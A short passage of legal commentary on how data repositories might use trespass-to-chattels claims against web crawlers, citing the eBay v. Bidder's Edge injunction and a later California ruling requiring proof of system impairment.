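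Some repositories might do better with the older claim that a crawler interferes with their property. In 2000 a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge, a site that compared online auctions, to stop crawling eBay without permission. Its crawler made about 100,000 requests a day, roughly 1.5 percent of eBay's total. The judge reasoned that if the court allowed this, other companies would do the same and together they could overload the site, which is also the reason to limit the combined traffic from all crawlers.

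California's highest court later narrowed this kind of claim by requiring proof that the intruder impaired the computer system or threatened to. A repository that logged a crash may have that proof. An injunction would not burden a small developer whose crawler did no such harm, and the threat of one could bring a company that had refused to sign back into negotiations.
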